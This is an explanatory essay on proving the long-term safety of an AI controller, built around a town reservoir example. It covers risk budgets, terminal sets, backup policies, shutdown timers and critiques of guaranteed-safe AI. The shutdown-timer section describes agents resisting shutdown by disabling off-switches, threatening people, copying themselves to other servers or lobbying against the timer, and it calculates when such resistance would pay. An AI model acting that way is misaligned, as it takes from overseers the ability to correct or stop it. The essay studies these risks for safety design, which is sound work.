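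Another remedy is to fix in advance how much risk each future step may carry, so that a plan cannot shift risk from later steps to its first one. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) uses the same allocation every time it replans, and its bound for the whole period holds as long as every replanning problem has a solution.

Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one. Every plan runs to the end of the mission, and a new plan's probability of staying safe must be at least a set fraction of the old plan's, both measured from the present state. If the first plan has a 99.5% chance of staying safe and the later fractions multiply to 0.995, the mission has at least a 99% chance of staying safe. The old plan always meets the requirement, so the planner is never left without a permitted plan.

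*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves that, for linear systems, the risk limits in the plan also hold at every later time as the controller keeps replanning, without needing a budget. But each limit covers a single moment, so the town would still have to add them up.

### A finite total over unlimited time

If nobody adds to the budget, it has to last for as long as the system runs. For a system with no end date, the allowances for the windows must have a finite sum, which shrinking alone does not guarantee. The table compares two schedules for daily windows, where k is the day number.

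| Day | Allowance shrinks as 1/k | Allowance shrinks as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 164 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,400 |
| 365 | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| 3,650 | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Sum over all days | No limit | 1% |

The first schedule's sum is only about 0.9% after ten years, but it passes 1% after about 34 years and eventually exceeds any limit. The second schedule's sum never exceeds 1%, but after ten years the schedule allows less than a thousandth of the daily risk that the town's ten-year limit allows.

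The world model would have to improve just as fast, because its error in each window adds to the risk. New records alone would not improve it fast enough, since the typical error in an estimated frequency after k days shrinks only as 1/√k, and the sum of those errors grows without limit. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar barrier for a system that learns to tell safe from unsafe. If its allowance shrinks as a power of the step number n and has a finite sum, the number of labelled examples it needs by step n grows faster than n². A system that gets a constant number of examples per step will eventually have too few.

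Scrivens studies an AI that keeps proposing changes to itself, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. If the gate relies on features that safe and unsafe changes share, it can pass fewer unsafe changes only by rejecting more safe ones. Under the power-law schedules, such a gate accepts only a finite number of improvements on average. In one example, a gate strict enough to pass only one in a million unsafe changes would accept about 87 out of a million safe ones. A gate that requires a proof could accept about 500,000, and its allowance could be zero from the start, since a sound proof never passes an unsafe change. That zero still depends on the model used in the proof. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) states that a bound on a model's error in one step cannot, in general, be extended over unlimited time.

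Physical limits can make the later risks exactly zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with random disturbances of limited size. It proves that such a system can stay safe for ever with positive probability only if the safe region contains a smaller region that the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbances. For the reservoir, this could be a range of levels from which the spillway can carry away the largest physically possible flood. Once the lake is in that range, later windows add no risk, so the verifier only has to bound the risk before it gets there.

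If there is no such range, then from every water level some run of storms would overtop the dam, and over unlimited time such a run will eventually occur. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for any control policy. Wu and colleagues can estimate the risk of the first stage from samples, without knowing how likely each disturbance is. But they need to know exactly how the system responds to a disturbance and how large a disturbance can be, and the maximum size is hard to establish for floods.

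Yan and colleagues keep the sum finite by counting later violations less. With a discount of 0.1% per day, an overtopping ten years from now counts only 2.6% as much as one today. A constant daily risk of 1 in 100,000 then has a discounted total of 1%, although the actual probability of overtopping is 3.6% within ten years and approaches 100% in the long run. The discount does not make the dam safer, but it helps the controller find a plan when disturbances have no upper limit.

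### Checking a long-term probability one moment at a time

In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) try to get long-term safety from a check that covers only the next instant. Ordinary checks of this kind test whether the system is about to leave the safe region. When disturbances have no upper limit, there is always a small chance that it will, and these chances add up over time.

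Their certificate watches the long-term probability of safety instead. Let F be the probability that the system stays safe over some longer period, given its present state, and let 1 − ε be the required value. At every moment, the controller may choose only actions for which

expected rate of change of F ≥ −k (F − (1 − ε)),

where k is a positive constant. Suppose that the town requires 99% and k is 0.1 per day. When F is 99.5%, it may fall by 0.05 percentage points a day on average. At 99% it may not fall at all, and at 98% it has to rise by at least 0.1 points a day. The theorem is that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always obeys this rule, the average of F over all possible runs never drops below 1 − ε.

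The period used in F is either a moving window or a countdown. A moving window always covers the same length of time from the present, such as the next 30 days. A countdown covers the time left until a set end date, so it gets shorter every day. The 2021 paper calls the moving window "fixed" and the countdown "receding". A later version, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024), defines the terms the same way in its prose but swaps them in one of its formulas, so readers have to check which period each result uses.

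A moving 30-day window with a 1% limit allows the town up to a 1% chance of harm in each 30-day period. But ten years contain about 122 such periods, and their 1% limits add up to more than 100%. A countdown to the end of the ten years avoids this because F then covers all the remaining time.

The certificate saves computing time during operation, but someone has to calculate F beforehand, by simulating many runs or by working backwards from the end of the period. Either way, the model has to be right about the whole period, even if that is ten years and each check takes only a moment.

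### What fresh observations gain

The risks of the windows add up, but each window can carry much less risk when it is shorter. Every new measurement replaces the error that has built up since the last one with a new error that hasn't had time to grow.

Take a storm whose position the forecasters know to within 1 km, with an error that doubles every two days. After ten days without a new measurement, the error is 32 km. With a new measurement every morning, it never exceeds 1.4 km. If the chance of a harmful mistake is proportional to the error at each moment, the error added up over time is what counts. For one window of T days, with a starting error δ₀ that grows at the rate λ, this is

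δ₀ (e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

One ten-day window gives 89 km-days, where a km-day is an error of 1 km that lasts for a day. Ten one-day windows give 12 km-days in total, about 7.5 times less. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of error, always starting from 1 km.

| How the error changes | One ten-day window | Ten one-day windows | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 days | 89 | 12 | 7.5 times |
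| Doubles every 5 days | 22 | 11 | 2 times |
| Stays the same | 10 | 10 | None |
| Halves every 2 days | 2.8 | 8.5 | A loss |

So frequent checks help most in chaotic systems, where long forecasts are worst. The loss in the last row occurs because the operators discard a forecast that has become more accurate than the instrument. They would do better to combine the forecast with the instrument's reading.

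Starting a new window does not reduce an error that stays the same. If the gauge reads 20 cm too high today, it will read 20 cm too high tomorrow. Looking again also doesn't help if the model has the wrong rules or leaves out a cause, such as the hillside that could slide into the lake, because all ten proofs then rely on the same mistake. Observations reduce such errors only if someone uses them to correct the gauge or the model.

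Huang and colleagues compare planning without future observations to navigating moving traffic with closed eyes. In their junction test, two of the planners used the same pessimistic forecasts, but one planned only once and the other replanned every second. The first collided in 0.7% of trials and the second in 0.1%, and the second also scored slightly better on driving performance. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only about seven collisions in the first case and one in the second.

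### When a later check fails

New observations can also raise the estimated risk. The dam may pass today's check and fail one next month, even if nobody has made a mistake.

There is a limit to how often this should happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, and so on for every other figure. Someone who uses all the available information in this way cannot expect tomorrow's figure to be higher on average than today's, or today's figure would already be higher. If the risk of some event is now a, the probability that the estimate ever reaches a higher level c is therefore at most

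a / c.

We can see why by following the estimate until it reaches c or the matter is settled. The average of the final figures must still be a. Every case that reached c has a final figure of at least c, and no figure can be below zero, so the share of cases that reached c cannot exceed a/c. The general form is Ville's inequality, a standard tool for safety proofs over unlimited time. Bengio and colleagues' argument about the share price uses the same reasoning.

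The limit is not very reassuring for the town. Suppose the controller starts with a 0.5% risk of overtopping before a set end date, and the town will withdraw its approval if the risk for the remaining time ever reaches 1%. The chance of this can be as high as 50%. Lowering it to 5% would require an initial risk of 0.05%. The formula covers only a fixed event, such as overtopping before a set date. With a moving window, the event changes every day, and the estimate may rise every autumn because the window now includes the wet season.

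Soon after discovering asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, astronomers found that it might hit Earth in December 2032. The estimated probability passed 1% in late January 2025 and rose to about 3% in February, then fell within about a week to a few thousandths of a percent.

A simplified picture explains both the rise and the fall in the probability. The asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long strip, and the probability of impact is the share of the strip that Earth covers. If the strip is 100 Earths long, the probability is 1%. New observations then shorten the strip to 33 Earths. There is a one in three chance that Earth still lies inside it, in which case the probability rises to 3%, and a two in three chance that Earth lies outside, in which case it falls to zero. The one in three chance equals a/c. The rise from 1% to 3% was therefore unsurprising, and so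 was the fall, since about 97% of asteroids that reach 3% should miss. Similarly, a controller that switches to its backup policy when the risk reaches 3% will usually do so when no harm was coming.

Later checks can fail more often than a/c if the verifier reports the worst case over several models. Suppose the model with the highest figure today is the right one. Its figure will not rise on average, but after the next observation another model may have a higher figure, which the verifier will then report. The worst case can therefore rise on average even though each model is consistent.

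Control engineers face the same difficulty. Wang and Gros prove that the probability of completing a mission safely stays, on average, at or above the required level as the mission goes on, but note that an unlucky run can bring it below that level. One response is to relax the limit. Yan and colleagues reset it at every step to a value that the previous plan, adjusted for the latest disturbance, can still meet. They prove that the original discounted limit still holds when judged from the start. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) looks for the smallest relaxation that makes the problem solvable again. The town may find this hard to accept, because in an unlucky run the controller would keep operating at a higher risk than the town agreed to.

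A planner can also choose plans that make later failures unlikely. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) describes a planner that accounts for what it might observe and how each observation would change its estimate of safety. Suppose that under one plan, tomorrow's readings have a 10% chance of raising the estimated risk to 5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. The average is 0.59%, so the plan meets a 1% limit today but has a 10% chance of failing it tomorrow. An ordinary limit on the average does not distinguish this plan from one with a steady risk of 0.59%. The planner in the paper can reject the first plan because it separately limits the probability that any later estimate will fall short of the required safety.

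## What must be true when each window ends?

A failed check does no harm if the system still has a safe way out. Adding up the risks of the windows does not show that a safe way out exists, because a system can pass every check while heading for harm that nobody can still prevent.

### Passing every check on the way to a crash

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. Suppose its verifier repeatedly proves that the car will hit nothing in the next two seconds. The car covers 60 m in that time, so a wall 70 m ahead has no effect on the proof, and the calculated risk for the window is zero. But the crash is already unavoidable, because even if the car brakes immediately, it will hit the wall at about 8 m/s.

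Checking more often does not prevent the crash, because the check cannot fail until the wall is within 60 m, and a car that starts braking at that distance hits the wall at 13 m/s.

*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls a state an "inevitable collision state" if every path the vehicle could follow from it eventually leads to a collision. The two-second check misses such states because it tests only whether the car is all right for now. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy a safety constraint now from the smaller set from which the system can keep satisfying it. The car 70 m from the wall is only in the larger set.

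The same problem can develop more slowly in the reservoir. Suppose the lake has room for 10 million more cubic metres, the controller can release at most 2 million a day, and a week of storms is about to bring in 5 million a day. Even at full release, the lake gains 9 million in three days, so a three-day check passes, but the lake overtops on the fourth day. To prevent this, the controller would have had to start lowering the lake about six days before the storms.

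A longer window can fix this. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes tests of autonomous vehicles in which a safety controller takes over when the predicted motion looks dangerous. Predicting much further ahead eliminated all the collisions, but the safety controller then took over far more often. The paper also points out that ruling out inevitable collisions completely would require reasoning about an unlimited future, which is infeasible in practice. Five seconds is enough for a car approaching a wall, because the car can stop in that time, but for most systems nobody knows in advance how long the window must be.

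### Ending each window in a safe state

The remedy in control theory is to require each window to end in a state from which a backup policy can keep the system safe.

The car's backup policy is to brake and stay put. If the verifier runs once a second, it has to prove that the car can drive for one more second and then brake to a standstill without hitting anything. This takes 30 + 75 = 105 m of clear road. The table shows a car approaching a wall under each kind of check.

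| Distance to the wall | Two-second check | Check that includes braking |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | Pass | Pass |
| 110 m | Pass | Pass |
| 80 m | Pass | Fail; the car brakes and stops 5 m short |
| 50 m | Fail; the car brakes and hits the wall at 17 m/s | |

Each window must end in a state from the terminal set. Every state in this set must be safe, and the set must be invariant under the backup policy, meaning that the policy never takes the system out of it. For the car, "standing still, clear of obstacles" is such a set, as long as nothing else moves.

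The terminal set can be small. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that planning ahead enlarges the region where the system can operate, because the system only has to be able to reach the terminal set by the end of the window. The reservoir's terminal set could be the levels at which the spillway can carry away any possible flood. The controller could let the lake rise above those levels whenever it can prove that it can safely return the lake to them within ten days.

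A planning method is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that another will exist at the next check. Call a plan acceptable if it is safe for N steps and ends in the terminal set. The proof is by induction:

1. The operators start the system only when they have an acceptable plan.
2. The controller carries out the plan's first step.
3. The remaining N − 1 steps are still safe and still end in the terminal set.
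4. Adding one step of the backup policy gives a plan of N steps again. The system is in the terminal set before this step, and the backup policy keeps it there.
5. An acceptable plan therefore exists at the next check, and the argument repeats for every check after that.

*SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses this construction for a quadrotor drone, joining the tail of the old plan to one stretch of the terminal controller. The resulting plan is needed only to prove that a safe option exists, and the drone can fly a better plan if the planner finds one.

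### When the next check fails

The induction shows that an acceptable plan exists, but the computer may not find a new one in time. The controller can then continue with the old plan, which is still valid. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) includes this fallback in its proof. Whenever the search for a new safe plan fails, the car reuses the previous plan with its first step removed.

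If the search keeps failing, the plan gets shorter each time. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proves safety by showing that a plan of N steps now implies a workable plan of N − 1 steps at the next check. When no steps are left, the system is in the terminal set and the backup policy takes over, so a failed check reduces performance but not safety.

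In another version, called model predictive shielding, the system simulates one fixed backup policy before each action. If the simulation shows that the backup would still work after the action, the system takes it. Otherwise it applies the backup at once.

All these arguments assume that the system is roughly where the old plan predicted. The 2018 filter allows for some error by keeping its plans a margin away from every limit, but its guarantee holds only while the model's errors stay within a range estimated at a chosen confidence level. If an unexpected gust or flood causes more error than the margin allows, the old plan may no longer be safe. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) softens the limits so that the planner always has a plan, then steers the system back to where the original limits hold. This method helps the system recover but can't undo harm that has already happened.

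A learned world model needs a further condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) requires each plan to end in the terminal set with the model's uncertainty below a fixed ceiling. Without the ceiling, a plan could pass because the model predicts that it ends in the terminal set, even if that prediction is highly uncertain.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) lists ways a robot can collide even after simulating its backup policy. The robot may start in a state from which the backup already fails. The simulation may end before the collision would occur. The environment may also be random, as when a new ball flies at the robot from a different direction than the simulated one. For random environments, the paper suggests estimating the probability of a collision from earlier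 runs of the backup policy, which replaces the certain guarantee with a probability.

### A guarantee with no end date

A guarantee over unlimited time is possible despite randomness. Wu and colleagues showed in a November 2026 paper that such guarantees require a region the system never leaves. They also prove how likely the system is to stay safe if it starts outside that region.

These bounds require knowing how the system responds to a disturbance and how large a disturbance can be. They also assume that the response is continuous, that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and that every part of the disturbances' possible range has a positive probability.

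The method looks for a function that gives each state a score. The score is zero or less outside the safe region, and at each step it must grow by at least a factor γ, which is greater than 1, until the system reaches the invariant region. Outside the invariant region the score cannot exceed some maximum H. A system that starts with a score of β or more and keeps growing at this rate therefore arrives within

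K = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. If H is 1, β is 0.2 and γ is 1.5, K is 4. From samples of the disturbances, the method establishes that the score grows as required with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. The theorem then says that the system stays safe for ever with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᴷ.

The exponent includes only the steps needed to reach the invariant region, because no risk remains after that. The result also has a separate probability δ, the chance that the samples were misleading, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1%.

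The paper's first example is a system of two variables that must stay inside a circle. The invariant region fills only 10% of the circle, but with ε at 3% the method certifies 87% of the circle. The lower bound on the probability of staying inside falls from 97% for states one step from the invariant region to 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. One starting state has a bound of 94% for unlimited time. An earlier method without an invariant region gives a bound of 0.97ⁿ for n steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps.

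In a predator-prey model, the researchers replaced an invariant region covering 66% of the safe region with one covering 12%, and the share of the safe region they could certify fell only from 94% to 89%. Across nine test systems, the largest with only six variables, the method certified more states at a required probability of 80% than two methods that plan for the worst possible disturbance.

A town would not accept a bound of 80%, but the theorem can also show what a 99% guarantee would require. If the reservoir could always reach its invariant range within five days, ε would have to be about 0.2%. With a score function as simple as the one in the first example, Wu and colleagues' sampling formula gives a requirement of about 23,000 daily observations, or 63 years of records. If there were no invariant range, a 99% guarantee for ten years would require an ε of 2.7 in a million and more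 than 45,000 years of records.

Rainfall on successive days is not independent, so the town could not apply the formula directly. The larger difficulty is that the assumed invariant range may be wrong. If a flood exceeds the assumed maximum once in 1,000 years on average, the ten-year risk is about 1% after all.

### The long-term claim moves to the backup policy

Although the window is short, the terminal condition is a claim about all the time that follows. The claim that a backup policy can keep the lake safe, starting from a certain water level, covers every storm for as long as the guarantee lasts. Re-verification therefore still depends on a long-term claim, but that claim is now about the backup policy instead of the AI's own policy.

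That is often a great improvement, because the main controller may be a large neural network that behaves differently in millions of situations, whereas the backup can be a simple rule that only has to work in a small set of states. A parked car stays where it is, so no one needs to forecast its position next week. The claim can hold for a long time without a long forecast, as in proofs that rely on a conserved quantity such as energy.

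But the backup must then be very reliable. Let a be the largest risk in each window under the main controller, and b the largest risk each time the backup takes over, up to the moment when the main controller resumes. For n windows and m takeovers, the total risk is at most

na + mb.

Suppose the proofs for the main controller are perfect, so a is zero, and the backup fails in 0.5% of takeovers because a gate jams. With two takeovers a year, the bound for ten years is 10%. To keep it within the town's 1%, the backup can fail in at most one takeover in 2,000. Showing this from experience alone would take about 6,000 takeovers without a failure. The operators could hold drills, but a drill on a calm day is weak evidence of how the backup would perform in a storm, when the main controller is most likely to fail its check.

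### When is there a safe backup?

Stopping suits a car because a stationary car can usually stay safely where it is. But a car that stops on a railway crossing is not safe, and another driver can swerve into a car's path and leave it no way to avoid a collision. Vehicles can keep the ability to stop and still make progress. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) gives a method for vehicles at a junction that always keeps a collision-free braking path available, and proves that every vehicle gets across in a finite time. The proof assumes that such a path exists at the start and that the time steps are short enough.

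A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle. The 2024 paper on steep terrain calls such safe endings "safe periodic sets" because the aircraft repeats the same path. A small drone that flies at 15 m/s and banks at 30 degrees needs a circle about 80 m across, so in a narrow valley it must always be able to reach a place wide enough to turn. Its battery limits how long it can circle, so this backup only gives it time to find a landing place.

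For an AI that runs a service, switching off may be one of the more dangerous actions. If the reservoir's controller stops while the gates are closed, the lake keeps filling. If it first opens them fully, it may flood the valley below. A spillway that works without a controller is a much better backup, and so is a trained crew that can take over the gates. But after five years of successful automation, the people who knew how to run the dam by hand may have retired. The check on each window would have to confirm that a crew is still available and that the water is low enough.

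The backup policy is central to version 1.1 of Dalrymple's plan for ARIA. It should satisfy the safety specification in a wider variety of situations than the main policy, with stronger guarantees, and in return it may perform the task less well. Dalrymple also suggests a verifier fast enough to run during operation, and monitors that check for signs that the real world has departed from the model. Ammann kept this arrangement in version 2.0, where engineers certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as one system. Certifying them together is important because even a good backup can't help if the monitor hands over too late. The backup may still not handle every situation, so the main policy must also avoid states that the backup cannot handle.

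One specification in version 1.1 limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. For a service that people rely on, what counts as harm depends on when "doing nothing" starts. A sudden shutdown that floods the valley is a harm compared with a town that never installed the controller and kept its crew. If the comparison starts this morning, with the crew long gone, the shutdown is itself "doing nothing", and the flood would not count as harm under the specification.

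### Harm that arrives after the window

A terminal condition about water levels does not cover everything an AI leaves behind. Suppose the controller sends some water through a side channel, where it washes 1 kg of an old pesticide into the ground each day. The groundwater moves half a metre a day towards a well 300 m away, so the pesticide arrives after 600 days. If the specification covers only harm within a ten-day window, the risk is zero in each of the first 60 windows. By the time the well becomes unsafe, 600 kg of pesticide is already in the ground, and shutting the controller down does not remove it.

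As with the water level, the town can limit how much pesticide may be in the ground when a window ends. Suppose experts set the limit at 100 kg. If half of the pesticide breaks down every 30 days, the amount levels off at about 43 kg, and the controller can keep using the channel indefinitely. If it never breaks down, the controller must stop using the channel after 100 days. Each check is then short, but the experts had to work out the long-term effects to choose the limit.

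Released software is harder to deal with because it can copy itself or be copied by others. If an agent publishes a flawed program or starts a second agent on someone else's computer, that software can keep running after the first agent shuts down on time, and no backup policy on the original computer affects it. Engineers may find it easier to deny the agent any way to release software than to predict what the software would do.

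Lasting changes to institutions may be impossible to capture in a terminal condition. An AI that advises a government could persuade it to close an agency, and the loss might become apparent only in a crisis ten years later. There is no agreed measure of a government's capacity to correct its mistakes. The modeller could require that people remain able to reverse the change, but someone would have to define that ability precisely enough for a proof.

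### Agents with a time limit

Time limits are also meant to change what an AI has reason to do. *The shutdown problem* explains that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. It might disable its off-switch, make threats or copy itself to other servers. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposed replacing the shutdown button with a shutdown timer. People could then change course each time a timer runs out.

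The agent's reward would not depend on anything that happens after the timer expires. One way to make the agent stop on time is to penalise it heavily for still running at that moment. Let G be the most that its behaviour could add to its total reward before then, and let the penalty be C times G. An agent with a probability q of still running loses qCG on average and can gain at most G in return. So if the agent could have shut down with certainty, its best policy has a q of at most 1/C, which is 0.1% when C is 1,000.

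Dalrymple, commenting online as davidad, described agents that run for days at a time, after which human operators decide whether to deploy them again. Such an agent would pass most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, which it could redeploy automatically. In his original draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he had suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, which would leave time for almost any long-term scheme to succeed.

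A short time limit weakens an agent's incentive to resist shutdown but does not remove it. Suppose an agent could spend two days of its working time making sure that nobody can switch it off early, and that it otherwise faces a 5% chance of early shutdown. With a ten-day limit, it would lose at most half a day on average (5% of ten days) to early shutdown, so resisting is not worth two days of work. With a ten-year limit, it could lose up to about 180 days on average, so resisting is worthwhile. If the chance of early shutdown were 50%, even an agent with a ten-day limit might gain by resisting.

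A commenter asked what would stop the agent from persuading people that the timer is a bad idea. Dalrymple replied that the agent would have no reason to, unless training had given it goals other than its reward. He relies on formal verification to rule that out. So the timer doesn't replace the proof about the agent's behaviour, and that proof still depends on the world model.

The timer leaves the agent with no reason to care about anything that happens after it expires. If careful disposal of the pesticide takes an hour and dumping it would do no harm until after the timer expires, the agent gains by dumping it. It might also accept help from someone with longer-term plans and in return do them a favour that causes harm next year. The specification has to forbid such actions by covering what the agent leaves behind. Dalrymple requires the specification to be good enough to keep most people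 "physically and mentally intact", since otherwise nobody could use the next chance to change course.

Dalrymple also proposed penalising an agent for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. This could limit delayed harm without a forecast of each consequence, but it also gives the agent a reason to control unrelated events so that they go as expected. To counter this, he suggested building a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about people's behaviour into the model, so that leaving people alone becomes the best way to limit divergence. A commenter asked how to define divergence when every useful action has butterfly effects. Another replied that a time limit at least makes a plan less likely to change people's values as a side effect, though some such interference is inevitable.

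Dalrymple cautioned that running an agent, pausing it and then deciding whether to continue works only if the pause also interrupts training. Training adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards that follow. If rewards earned after a pause also shape behaviour before it, a hundred ten-day agents can learn to act like one agent with a thousand-day plan. Operators might have a similar effect if they tend to redeploy agents that have made themselves hard to replace. Such agents would become more common even though none of them gains any reward from it.

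In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 draft saying his ARIA plan had made it "largely outdated". The draft and the comments therefore show where his ideas came from but do not describe the current programme.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes an alternative that needs no fixed end date: training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a productive ten-day run to an unproductive one, but would have no preference between a ten-day run and a twenty-day run. The paper proves that, under further conditions, the agent ignores the probability of a longer or shorter run, and argues that this keeps it useful and easy to shut down.

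With either design, people must still be able to manage without the agent. If the town redeploys its controller every week for five years and lays off its crew during that time, the operators can still decline to redeploy it, but the lake will keep filling and there will be no crew to take over.

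## Does chaos defeat the case for guaranteed-safe AI?

Showing that backup policies, terminal conditions or shutdown timers will work requires a world model. Some critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough one, and chaos seems to support their doubt.

### The objection

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove what a real machine will do. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software would not fail from certain internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, which a single defective transistor could have ruined.

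Even a model with the right rules needs a starting state. Dickson notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. At best, he expects guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time".

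Chaos makes this worse, because even a large improvement in the data may extend a forecast only slightly. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts stresses that this limit applies to any intelligence. No player, human or artificial, can plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces. Some brain activity is chaotic too, and AI Impacts estimates that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. AI Impacts was discussing what an advanced AI could do, but a verifier faces the same limit. If harm depends on next month's weather or on one person's decision, the verifier cannot predict whether it will happen, however much computing power it has.

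Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues more broadly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof based on a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Jobst Heitzig raised a similar doubt in response to Omohundro (2024), *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. He asked what a guarantee about a model guarantees, given that every model is wrong to some extent.

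Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection from chaos and gave three replies.

### Including the uncertainty in the bound

One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that the model must be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can correctly bound a future temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. It also doesn't need a complete measurement of the starting state if it allows for a range of possible states. Martinez Suñé similarly replies to Dickson that the framework doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

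This reply shows how a bound can stay valid, but not that it will be useful. Chaos alone does not make the bound useless, because a rainfall model with the right probabilities can still use the base rate of overwhelming storms. The larger danger is a lack of trustworthy probabilities, since a model that lists possible storms without probabilities gives a bound of 1.

The reply also depends on modellers knowing how uncertain they are. Ammann quotes an objection from Tom Dietterich that safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. "Perfect" seems too strong, because overestimating the uncertainty still gives a valid bound. But the calculated uncertainty will not include a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as the hillside that could slide into the lake.

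Monitoring can catch some mistakes during operation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that estimates a learned model's prediction errors from live observations and adjusts its safety estimates to match. The method is meant to prevent overconfidence in unsafe situations, but it can only use errors that have begun to appear. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests that. Hatfield-Dodds argued otherwise in a comment on Ammann's post, calling monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. His request for a demonstration that cautious models can give useful bounds at all is better justified.

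Ammann's best example of a cautious model is a test for harmful viruses. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body for years. Ammann proposes instead checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. Each check covers a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could insert a dangerous DNA sequence directly into a cell.

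### Does a dangerous AI imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They reason that a world predictable enough for such plans to work is also predictable enough to model.

AI Impacts supports part of this. It describes a story where an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Chaos makes such a plan impossible because some link in the chain will be unpredictable, so a verifier doesn't need to guard against it.

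But an AI can cause harm without a plan. If the AI controlling the reservoir misjudges a storm and floods the town, it doesn't follow that the storm was predictable. Accidents may be more likely where prediction is hard.

Many plans also rely on constant correction instead of long forecasts. Suppose an error doubles every second. If left alone for a minute, it grows to about a billion billion times its original size. If an agent removes the error ten times a second, it grows by only 7% between corrections. A pilot can therefore reach a distant city through gusts that nobody forecast. AI Impacts similarly argues that people might partly control the weather by adjusting their interventions every day.

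Each attempt doesn't have to be reliable either. A hacking attempt that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent tries, if nobody stops the attacker after the early failures. Defenders can also use correction, for example by proving that a controller always reacts fast enough. But they have to cover every route to harm, because an attacker needs only one.

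Finally, the AI may predict better than its verifier, though chaos limits this advantage. In the storm example, an AI with a tenth of the verifier's starting error could predict only 6.6 days further ahead. The advantage could be much larger where chaos matters less, such as in finding flaws in software.

The AI can also plan with a model that nobody understands, whereas a safety proof needs one that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is only one level above no model. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics higher still. Ammann wants AI to help write the models but not to take over the work, since its mistakes or schemes could then end up in the model. A model simple enough to audit may be less accurate than the one the AI uses.

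### Do all safety methods need equally long forecasts?

The last of the three replies is that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann adds that it is not clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

All methods do rely on assumptions, but the assumptions differ in how far ahead they reach.

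| Method for the reservoir | Main assumption | Forecast needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year proof from a world model | The model covers everything relevant | Probabilities for ten years |
| Testing the controller for a year | Later conditions resemble the test | No forecast of events, but conditions must stay similar |
| A mechanical stop that keeps a gate from opening fully | The stop does not break or get removed | Only about the stop |
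| A crew that can take over | The crew notices trouble in time | Hours or days |
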